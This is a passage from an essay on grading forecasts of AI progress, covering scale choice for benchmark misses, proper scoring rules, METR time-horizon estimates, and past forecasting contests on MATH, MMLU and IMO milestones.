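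The choice of scale matters for real benchmarks too. The largest jump in the best FrontierMath score, measured in percentage points, was from 40.7% to 87%, a gain of 46 points. The earlier jump from 2% to 24% was only 22 points, but it was larger in log-odds, at 2.7 compared with 2.3.

### The argument that capability has no equal steps

Log-odds change the size of a miss but do not show that the new size is right. In 2026 some critics of AI progress charts argued that no size is right. Saying that one forecast missed by twice as much as another requires a scale on which each step represents the same amount of the thing measured, as a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10° and at 30°. Benchmark scores can rank systems, since one that scores 60% is probably better than one that scores 40%. But any rescaling that preserves the ranking fits the evidence equally well, and some rescalings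 turn a small miss into a large one. Benchmark designers also pick tasks that current systems can almost do, so the spacing of the scores partly reflects the designers' choices.

If the critics are right, many common claims lose their precise meaning. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that progress on Anthropic's AECI, an index of benchmark scores, had sped up 1.9-fold since that month. That figure would rise if the top of the index were stretched and fall if it were squeezed. The same is true of pace multipliers, which compare the speed of progress with a forecast path.

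One argument for log-odds is that, in the Rasch model, a unit of ability changes the odds of success by the same factor on every task. This holds only if all tasks respond equally sharply to ability. Even then, equal steps in the odds of solving test tasks may not be equal steps in useful work.

Another reply is to measure capability in units that already have equal steps, such as hours. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. But hours are an odd scale for capability. METR (2026), in a January note on the method's limits, gives about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and its estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, Opus 4.6 would have added more than all earlier AI progress combined. METR usually plots time horizons on a logarithmic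 axis, where each doubling counts the same.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. They used METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task was for the systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any smooth rising curve, and the one they fitted was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

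To check their two models, they repeatedly set aside about a fifth of the task families, fitted the models to the rest and scored the predictions for the missing families. Both models beat the straight line on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, dating from around the time of GPT-4. For the strongest systems, the fits nearly coincide, so the finding matters most for grading forecasts about that earlier period. But tasks longer than 30 hours, which the set lacked, could also have a flat stretch.

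Their study also gives METR's chart some support. They calculated an ability score for each system, and after rescaling, the scores matched the logarithms of METR's time horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. The logarithmic axis thus seems to work well as an ability scale even where the label in minutes is wrong. But both calculations use the same tasks and assume the same S-shaped curve, so the match doesn't refute the critics.

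The remaining option is an index that combines benchmarks. Epoch AI (2026) says it built its Capabilities Index because single benchmarks were saturating, so no one score could compare the leading systems. The index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each system. Averaging makes it less sensitive to any one test's quirks. But the gaps between systems still depend on an assumed curve linking ability to scores, and they can shift when the mix of benchmarks changes.

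I think the critics are right that "twice as large a miss" has no meaning until someone names a scale. But forecasters usually predict a specific published number, and we can ask how much that number surprised them without assuming that the benchmark's steps are equal.

### What survives a change of scale

Suppose a grader replaces the benchmark score *y* with *x* = *g*(*y*), where *g* is any smooth function that keeps the order, such as log-odds. The probability between two neighbouring scores doesn't change, but the distance between them does. If the new scale stretches that distance by a factor of *g*′(*y*), the height of the forecast curve must fall by the same factor:

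new density = *f*(*y*) / *g*′(*y*).

Taking logarithms, every forecaster's log score changes by −ln *g*′(*y*). This amount depends on the result and the scale but not on the forecast, so it cancels when one forecaster's score is subtracted from another's:

[ln *f*_A(*y*) − ln *g*′(*y*)] − [ln *f*_B(*y*) − ln *g*′(*y*)] = ln *f*_A(*y*) − ln *f*_B(*y*).

Stretching the scale without reordering the scores also leaves the outcome's percentile unchanged, because the same share of probability still lies below the result. Excess surprise, the log score compared with what the forecaster should have expected, does change, because the scale is stretched by different amounts at the result and at the other values the forecaster thought possible.

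For CRPS, changing the scale changes how much each threshold counts, which can reverse a ranking. On a log-odds scale, a one-point band near 98% counts about 13 times as much as one near 50%. Suppose forecasters C and D predict a time horizon, with medians of 6 and 30 hours. Both use a bell curve on the natural logarithm of hours with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives about a two-in-three chance of landing within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The result is 15 hours.

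| Grade | C | D | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, in hours | −4.6 | −3.9 | D by 0.72 |
| Log score, in log hours | −1.9 | −1.2 | D by 0.72 |
| CRPS, in hours | 6.6 | 10.1 | C |
| CRPS, in log hours | 0.65 | 0.45 | D |

C's median was 9 hours too low and D's was 15 hours too high, so C was closer in hours. But the result was 2.5 times C's median and half of D's, so D was closer by ratio. Anyone who ranks forecasters by CRPS should therefore state which scale they used and why. For time horizons, I would use a log scale, because forecasters mostly disagree about growth rates.

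### Averaging CRPS over different questions

A grader can't average a CRPS of 8 benchmark points with one of $10 billion. The usual solution is to divide each score by some typical size for that question, as *ForecastBench-Sim* did for its simulated worlds. The divisor determines how much each question counts in the average.

In an invented example, two forecasters each answer one question about a benchmark and one about annual investment. Forecaster E misses by 8 points and $10 billion, and forecaster F misses by 15 points and $4 billion. If the grader divides each miss by the question's range, 100 points and $50 billion, E averages 0.14 and F averages 0.115, so F wins. If the grader divides by the typical yearly change, 20 points and $25 billion, E averages 0.40 and F averages 0.46, so E wins. A billion dollars counts as much as two benchmark points under the first method and 0.8 points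 under the second. Either method is acceptable, but a grader who chooses between them after seeing the misses can decide which forecaster wins.

Dividing the score by the forecaster's own standard deviation is a mistake, because the scoring rule is then no longer proper. Someone who honestly reports a bell curve should expect a score of 0.56, while someone who reports an extremely wide curve gets 0.23 almost regardless of the result. The grader has to choose a divisor that doesn't depend on the forecast and fix it before the result is known. Differences between log scores need no divisor, since a nat is the same on every question.

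### When the benchmark runs out

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between strong systems. A forecaster who expected 85% and saw 99% knows that progress was faster than expected, but not how much faster, because a far more capable system would also have scored about 99%.

Log-odds don't solve this. They stretch the top of the scale, so the size of a miss there can depend on a single lucky answer. Tier 4 of FrontierMath has 48 private problems, according to Epoch AI. A system that goes from 24 solved to 25 gains 0.08 in log-odds, while one that goes from 46 to 47 gains 0.71.

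Faulty tasks make a miss even harder to measure. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks have a wrong answer key or can't be solved as written, a perfect system scores about 98%, and a forecaster who expected 99% will miss even if the system solves every sound task. METR warns in its January note that such a benchmark could saturate at 98%, and METR would then estimate every system's 99% time horizon as zero.

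A grader who knows the highest reachable score, *m*, can measure the shortfall from *m* instead of from 100%, using ln(*s* / (*m* − *s*)), where *s* is the score. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 96% is 0.98 if *m* is 100% and 1.45 if *m* is 98%. People seldom know *m* precisely, and a guess about a few broken tasks can make the same miss look about 50% larger.

When a result is known only to be at or above a ceiling *c*, the fair grade uses the probability that the forecast gave to that whole region:

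log score = ln(1 − *F*(*c*)).

Results below the ceiling get the ordinary log score. The combined rule is proper if the grader sets the ceiling in advance. The equivalent for CRPS is to stop adding up Brier scores at the ceiling.

METR's measurements have had such a ceiling. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Suppose a grader knows only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. C had given that a 2.5% chance and D a 90% chance, so C scores −3.7 and D −0.1. D leads by 3.6 nats whether the system could manage 17 hours or 200. If a longer test had shown 200, D's lead would have been 17 nats, so the ceiling removes most of C's penalty for a very large miss.

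### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. For the 29% of tasks with no usable human times, METR used an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

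A March note by METR (2026) sets out the calculation. The odds that a system succeeds on a task of length *t* are assumed to be

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^*β*,

where *h* is the system's 50% time horizon and *β* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR finds the *h* and *β* that best fit the passes and failures, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. With a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, for example, a system should solve 80% of tasks that take 72 minutes, half of those that take 12 hours and 20% of those that take 120.

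To get an interval, METR randomly redraws the data many times, first the task families, then the tasks, then the attempts, and refits the curve each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the resulting estimates, and it has usually extended about a factor of two above and below the main estimate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She notes that the set had only 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

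The interval is wide because the benchmark has so few hard tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR needs some tasks that the system fails so that it can bracket the system's ability. With few hard tasks, each random redraw can include more or fewer of the ones that Opus 4.6 solved, and the estimate moves a lot. The upper end moves furthest because no task was longer than 30 hours. When a redraw puts the 50% point beyond 30 hours, its position depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

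Because of the curve's assumed shape, better results can lower a model's estimated horizon. When METR edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few odd failures on easy tasks had made the original curve flatter, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length. Using only the private tasks gave an estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried correcting for errors in the human times, which would lower the estimate by roughly 25% to 40%, though this range is very uncertain.

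The estimated growth rate is much more robust than the estimate of any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting the people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A forecast of how fast horizons grow is therefore easier to grade than a forecast that some system will reach a 12-hour horizon.

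### Grading against an uncertain result

Before grading a forecast against a measurement like this, one has to settle what the forecast was about. If the question was which number METR would publish, the result is simply 12 hours, and the forecaster should have made the curve wide enough to allow for METR's errors. If the question was about the system's true horizon, the grader should allow for them instead:

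log score = ln ∫ *f*(*x*) *m*(12 | *x*) d*x*,

where *m*(12 | *x*) is the chance (strictly, the density) of measuring 12 hours when the true horizon is *x*. This averages over all the true horizons that could have produced the measurement, weighted by how likely the forecaster thought each one.

For bell curves on the logarithm of hours, the variances of the forecast and the measurement error add. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is lopsided, but it is about as wide as that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.64. If C and D had forecast this system and the grader took the result of 12 hours as exact, C would be ahead by 0.72 nats, having made the result about twice as probable as D had. Including the measurement error shrinks C's lead to 0.27 nats, or about 1.3 times as probable. This is little reason to prefer C, especially since a result of 15 hours, also taken as exact, would have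 put D ahead by 0.72 nats.

The percentile of the outcome also becomes a range. Twelve hours was at the 92nd percentile of C's forecast, but across METR's interval the percentile could be anywhere from the 40th to almost the 100th. Averaging the ordinary log score over many plausible results rewards forecasters for adding the measurement error to their own curves, so it isn't a proper score for forecasts of the true horizon.

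### When the test changes

METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure. Harder tasks let the benchmark measure more capable models, but a forecast made on the old tasks needs converting before anyone can grade it on the new ones.

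*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined how well the public record supports such conversions, using 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions up to August 2026. Seven systems had horizons under both METR's original task set and its successor, Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, so a fourfold miss would have become a 5.3-fold miss. That figure is rough because it is based on only seven systems, and its 95% interval is 4.1-fold to 6.9-fold.

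Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, gaps between systems were about the same size on both tests, with a slope of 0.98. The slope was 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score. So whether a miss keeps its size when the test changes depends on the scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would require testing 23 to 31 systems on both versions, several times as many as either comparison had.

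Forecasts that predict capability from training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, are even harder to check. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public compute estimate and a METR horizon. Without both, a grader can't tell whether a forecast missed because developers used more compute than expected or because each unit of compute produced more capability than expected.

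The audit's sample is one researcher's selection, not a census, but 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1, which shows how much the evidence depends on one organisation. Those 52 results share tasks, human timings and a fitting method, so an error in any of these would shift many results at once. Five forecasts that all fell short of METR's measurements are therefore much weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI progress than five such misses on unrelated tests.

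## The 2021 and 2022 forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

In June 2022, AI systems scored far higher on MATH and MMLU than forecasters had predicted. The forecasters had given full probability distributions the year before, so we can calculate how far off they were. This is probably the first well-documented case of density forecasts of AI progress missing by a wide margin.

MATH is a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions, and a system has to write its own answer to each. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering subjects from high-school to professional level. Both are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025 a system had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. GPT-4 reached 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, close to the expert level of 89.8%.

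In 2021, MATH and MMLU both looked hard, and MATH looked nearly hopeless. Ajeya Cotra (2023) recalls in *Language models surprised us* that the best system solved about 7% of MATH when the benchmark came out that January. Its designers expected to need better algorithms because scores were rising so slowly with model size. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, though they had only an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand.

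### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt is a machine learning professor whose student Dan Hendrycks led the work on both benchmarks. In August 2021 his group launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Contestants gave a probability distribution for the best score any AI system would have reached by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Besides MATH and MMLU, the contest covered Something Something v2, which tests whether a system can recognise actions in video clips, and a version of the image test CIFAR-10 with pictures altered to fool the system. Two more questions were about computing power.

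Some 60 to 70 people took part in the contest. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for all four years, or about $20 per person per deadline. The contest seems to have been open to anyone, so Cotra is probably too generous in calling the contestants superforecasters.

On MATH, the crowd's central forecasts were 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt thought this was too fast, and wrote that he wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

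### The results of June 2022

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Miss in points | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

In 2022, models reached the MATH score that the crowd had forecast for 2025. Video recognition was slightly better than forecast, and resistance to altered images was slightly worse. The last result worried Steinhardt because it suggested that safety-related properties were improving more slowly than capabilities.

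The MATH miss was 3.6 times as large as the MMLU miss in percentage points and 4.4 times as large in log-odds. But the log-odds scale has its bottom at 0%, and guessing on every MMLU question yields about 25%. Measuring from 25%, with ln((*s* − 25) / (100 − *s*)) for a score of *s* percent, raises the MMLU miss to 0.56.

The misses can also be measured by the pace multiplier, which is the actual gain divided by the expected gain. The crowd expected the top MATH score to rise 5.8 points from its 2021 record of 6.9%, but it rose 43.4 points, a pace multiplier of 7.5 in points and 3.9 in log-odds. For MMLU, the multiplier in points was 1.8 using Cotra's starting score of 44%, or 2.4 using the 49.8% that one contestant recorded at the time.

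Two of the four results, those on MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of four such ranges about 5% of the time, so counting hits and misses gives only moderate evidence against the crowd. The size of the miss on MATH gives much stronger evidence. According to Cotra, the forecasters thought a score above 20% was extremely unlikely. If their forecast had been a bell curve with a 5% chance of passing 20%, its standard deviation would have been 4.4 points, and the result would have been 8.5 standard deviations above the middle. That is an excess surprise of about 35 nats, similar to that of a score of 80 for the invented forecasters A and B.

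### Did the platform make the forecasts too narrow?

Hypermind capped the standard deviation that contestants could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained that the cap made his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been. In his notes on MMLU he asked, "Why is the max SD so low???"

The interface's limit is a reasonable excuse for the MMLU forecast. A bell curve centred on 57.1% would have needed a standard deviation of 6.3 points, which is fairly modest, to put the result of 67.5% at its 95th percentile. Lifland thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the result if the interface had been less restrictive.

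The tool's limit is a weak explanation for the miss on MATH, where the same calculation gives 23 points. Lifland hadn't reached the limit on that question. He said that with a more flexible tool he would have put more weight on high scores, but he was 90% sure the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

The shape of the curve probably mattered more than its width. The record was already 6.9% and could only go up, yet a bell curve centred on 12.7% with a standard deviation of 23 points puts 40% of its probability below 6.9%. A sensible forecast would have put most of its probability near the old record, with a long tail to the right, but contestants couldn't easily draw that shape on Hypermind.

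Steinhardt also commissioned a forecast without these limits, paying about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and an interest in AI, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group's tool allowed a distribution of any shape. The 50.3% that AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of this forecast, so Samotsvety had given about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be at least that high. Since the best score can't fall over time, a consistent forecast for 2022 would have given that score at most about a 25% chance, and presumably far less. The forecast still underestimated progress, despite the better pay and interface.

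### A record on the last day

The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text. Steinhardt says the result appeared on the day of the deadline, while Cotra dates the paper to June 29, one day earlier. Until then the best published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%.

The crowd's 12.7% forecast was far too low, but it would have been too high by 5.8 points, or 0.67 in log-odds, if the deadline had been a few days earlier. Still, the forecasters may not have been simply unlucky.

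The later deadlines show that this would be too lenient. The same crowd had forecast 21% for June 2023, and the record on that date was 69.6%, a miss of 49 points, or 2.15 in log-odds. An earlier deadline would have delayed the bad grade by a year, but the forecasters' expectations for the next few years would have been no more accurate.

The timing shows that a MATH forecast for a single date was mostly a forecast of whether anyone would publish a strong paper by then. The natural distribution for such a forecast has one peak near the old record, in case nobody did, and another much higher, in case someone did.

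Forecasters in 2021 had some evidence that scores on MATH could rise sharply. One reader of Steinhardt's review, who admitted to writing with hindsight, thought that even a score of 80% deserved more than a 5% chance. Researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH, so the low scores were weak evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction. One precedent is not much of a base rate, but the contestants could have used it, and it closely resembles what happened on MATH.

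Low pay and lack of expertise may also have contributed. But Steinhardt, who knew the field and the benchmarks well, had expected even slower progress than the crowd, and he believed most machine learning researchers expected slower progress than he did. Hardly any researchers had recorded numerical forecasts, so his comparison with them rests on his impressions.

A comment under *Personal forecasting retrospective* warned against reading too much into these few results. An earlier analysis of Metaculus' AI questions had found weak evidence that the community there had instead overestimated progress. The commenter thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to outweigh the earlier findings.

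### The second round

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast distributions for June 30, 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile, and GPT-4's MMLU result of 86.4% fell at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were similar but slightly more optimistic about progress, and he judged that they did slightly better than his own.

Hypermind's forecasters had until August 14, a month longer than Steinhardt, and still missed badly on MMLU. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt wrote up his forecasts in July. He objected then that combining two published methods should give about 74.2%. The July median missed by 13.9 points, or 0.88 in log-odds. That miss was only a third larger than the year before in points, but twice as large in log-odds.

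One contestant didn't answer the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score, months before the public did. The forecasters who answered were guessing a result that some people had already seen, so part of the surprise came from the score being kept secret.

On MATH, however, Hypermind did better than Steinhardt, because its distribution was narrower and the result still fell inside it. That complicates the summary in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which says that Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins and that Steinhardt and Metaculus were the best calibrated. The first claim fits MMLU but not MATH in 2023, and the second rests on two results. Two outcomes near the middle of a forecaster's curves are consistent with good calibration, but they are even more likely if the curves are too wide.

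The paper behind the 69.6% also included a method that scored about 10 points higher, but it didn't count because its training used data that the question excluded. If it had counted, Steinhardt's slight overestimate on MATH would probably have become an underestimate.

Steinhardt then checked whether he had been right for the right reasons, using the reasoning he had published with his numbers. For MATH, he had listed possible sources of improvement, guessed how much each might add, and said a total of 14 points was easy to imagine. By his count, the gain was 18 points. Most of the sources on his list contributed, including a larger model and better step-by-step reasoning.

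He had also forgotten that larger models usually train on more data, which raises their scores further, and that a new record can come from a system with less specialised training than the previous one. The record-setting version of GPT-4 had trained on 1.5 billion tokens (pieces of words) of selected mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. These two oversights push the forecast in opposite directions, so his good grade on MATH may be partly due to errors that cancelled out.

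For MMLU, Steinhardt had expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models, and it did, by somewhat more than he thought. He had also expected better prompting methods to help. These existed by then, but nobody had formally reported MMLU scores with them, so they couldn't affect the result. He called his reasoning good but not great on MATH and fairly good on MMLU, which seems fair. We can learn more about a forecasting model from this sort of check than from one or two percentiles, but only if the forecaster writes the reasons down beforehand.

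His overall ranking put Metaculus and himself about level at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters from another tournament, with Hypermind last. He was grading his own forecasts along with the others. The AI experts and superforecasters hadn't forecast 2023, so he had to judge them some other way.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two groups came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the other half were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The tournament's main purpose was to compare their views on catastrophes and human extinction, and to see whether people who disagreed could persuade each other. The organisers also asked many short-term questions so that they could later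 check the participants' accuracy.

The tournament had four stages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how it worked. Participants first forecast alone and then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. The prizes rewarded accuracy on the questions for 2024 and 2030. Because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize for it, they also rewarded persuasive written arguments and good predictions of what other participants would say.

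The experts who finished were not a random sample of their fields. A reader commenting under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and several participants wrote there about how much work the tournament took.

Minerva's result came out while the tournament was under way. In the first stage, when the record MATH score was already 50.3% or about to be, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was 55%. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the Minerva paper. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was 80%, with a 95th percentile of 95%.

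The 2024 results weren't available when Steinhardt made his ranking, so he used Metaculus' latest forecast for 2024 instead. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the AI experts' 95th percentile were 15% and 30%. All four chances are well above 5%, so both groups looked too cautious, the superforecasters more so.

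The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the results that later occurred. QuALITY, the third benchmark, asks multiple-choice questions about long texts. The table also shows each probability *p* in bits of surprise, −log₂ *p*. Each extra bit means the forecaster had thought the outcome half as likely.

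| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Bits | Domain experts | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 | 25% | 2.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 | 43.5% | 1.2 |

Both groups were further out on a fourth AI question, about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What a probability of 9.3% means here

A benchmark score can take so many values that a density forecast gives any exact score, such as 87.92%, almost zero probability. The institute's summary doesn't explain how it calculated its figures, and there are two natural ways to do it.

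One way to measure the surprise in bits is to divide the scale into bands and report the forecast probability of the band that contained the result. This gives an ordinary log score. The score depends on the width of the bands, but the difference between two groups' scores hardly changes with it.

The other way is to report the probability of a result at least as high as the actual one. The 9.3% would then mean that the MATH result was at the superforecasters' 91st percentile. This reading seems more likely, because 43.5% is a lot of probability for one band of scores, though the bands could have been wide.

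If the second reading is right, the bits should be compared with 1.44 rather than zero, because even a forecaster whose curves are correct will average 1.44 bits of surprise. On that baseline, the superforecasters were about 2.0 bits more surprised than they should have expected to be on MATH, 2.4 on MMLU and 0.9 on QuALITY. The experts were about 0.8 bits more surprised than expected on MATH and 0.6 on MMLU, and slightly less surprised than expected on QuALITY.

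The surprise over the three benchmarks totals 9.5 bits for the superforecasters and 5.4 for the experts. If the curves had been right and the three results independent, a total at least as high as the superforecasters' would occur about 4% of the time, and one at least as high as the experts' about 27% of the time. The experts' record is thus unremarkable, and the superforecasters' is moderately bad. Both totals are far below the surprise on MATH in June 2022.

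Even 4% probably makes the superforecasters look worse than they were. The three results were not independent, because better language models raised the scores on all three tests. Anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 would be surprised by several results because of that one mistake.

The second reading also makes the comparison between the groups less fair than it looks. Grading people by the chance they gave to a result at least this high is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who predicted 100% on every benchmark would never be surprised. The experts had given higher forecasts and the results were high, so this measure was bound to favour them. It doesn't show whether they would also have done better on a benchmark where progress stalled.

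Steinhardt's stand-in may also have been too harsh on both groups. If the superforecasters gave a 7.2% chance to an MMLU result at least as high as the real one, the result was below their 95th percentile, although Metaculus had given about even odds that it would be above that percentile. This inference isn't certain, because the institute may have averaged individual forecasters' probabilities, and the average could be 7.2% even if many of them gave such a result almost no chance.

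## Milestones that arrive early: grading forecasts of dates

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted when AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%.

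Forecasts of dates need somewhat different grading from forecasts of benchmark scores. A benchmark has a best score on any given day, but a milestone may not have happened yet when someone checks the forecasts, and it may never happen.

### Probability on every date, and on never

A forecast over dates is a density forecast of the day something happens. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published three such forecasts in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The researchers belong to the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI. They forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

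| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three curves are lopsided. Lifland put his 10th percentile less than three years before his median and his 90th more than 40 years after it. The last 10% of his probability covers every date after October 2070 and the chance that an Automated Coder never arrives. "Never" needs its own share of the probability. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of never, but draws a curve over dates that adds up to 100%, makes every date 25% more probable than they believe.

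The log score then has the same two forms as for a saturated benchmark, with the review date *T* in place of the ceiling. If the milestone happened on date *t*, the score is ln *f*(*t*), where *f* is the forecast's density in probability per year. If it hasn't happened by *T*, the score is ln(1 − *F*(*T*)), the logarithm of the probability that the milestone happens after *T* or never.

Kokotajlo put 40% of his probability for the arrival of an Automated Coder on the ten months from January to November 2027, an average density of 48% per year. Lifland spread 40% over the 31 months from June 2027 to January 2030, an average of 15% per year. If an Automated Coder arrives in September 2027, Kokotajlo scores −0.7 and Lifland −1.9, using these averages. If there is still none in April 2030, Kokotajlo scores −2.3 and Lifland about −0.7.

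The "not yet" score equals the total a grader would get by scoring a yes-or-no question every year. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 10% chance each year, as long as it hasn't happened. Each year without the milestone gets a score of ln 0.9, or −0.105 nats, and three such years total −0.32. The forecaster's probability of "not yet" after three years is 0.9³, or 73%, and its logarithm is also −0.32.

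CRPS works the same way if the grader adds up Brier scores over dates, from the day of the forecast to *T*, which gives a result in years. The grader has to stop at *T* on every question, even if the milestone has already happened and the outcomes for later dates are therefore known. Otherwise, dates after *T* would count only when the answer is yes, and forecasters could improve their grades by raising their probabilities for all those dates.

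The three August forecasts are also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows it down and the Automated Coder arrives in 2035, the forecasts can't be graded. That is reasonable, but graders will have to agree on what counts as a deliberate slowdown, and people whose forecasts were too early will have an incentive to find one.

### Early by years or by a ratio

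A milestone expected in 30 years that arrives in 29 is a year early, and so is a milestone expected in two years that arrives in one year. But the second forecaster seems to have been much more wrong about how fast things were moving. The ratio of the expected wait to the actual wait is 1.03 for the first forecast and 2 for the second.

The case for ratios is that AI forecasters are mostly unsure about how fast progress will be. If progress is twice as fast as forecast, every wait halves, so the ratio of forecast wait to actual wait is 2 for both near and far milestones, while the error in years is larger for later ones. This ratio is the pace multiplier applied to dates.

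Benjamin Todd (2026) gives a rule of thumb in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that whatever AI company leaders expected in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months, a pace of 0.33 to 1. A six-month forecast could therefore be up to a year late. If the same ratio held for a ten-year forecast, the delay could be 20 years.

For someone who has to prepare, it is better to measure a forecast's error in years than as a ratio. A ministry that needs five years to change its exams cares only whether it had five years, whatever fraction of the expected wait that was. Ratios can also make small delays sound worse. *Checking in on AI-2027* compared a scenario published in April 2025 with events and found that the scenario's predictions for August had come true in September, "late by weeks, not months". Measured from publication, the wait was about six months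 instead of about five, which is a pace of 0.83.

A ratio also depends on when the forecast was made. If a forecaster repeats the same date every year until the milestone arrives, the ratio gets more extreme each time, although the error in years stays the same. Reports of a ratio should therefore include the date of the forecast. The choice between years and ratios doesn't affect the difference between two forecasters' log scores, for the same reason that rescaling a benchmark doesn't, but it can change which of them scores better on CRPS.

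### Why the first milestones to settle are the early ones

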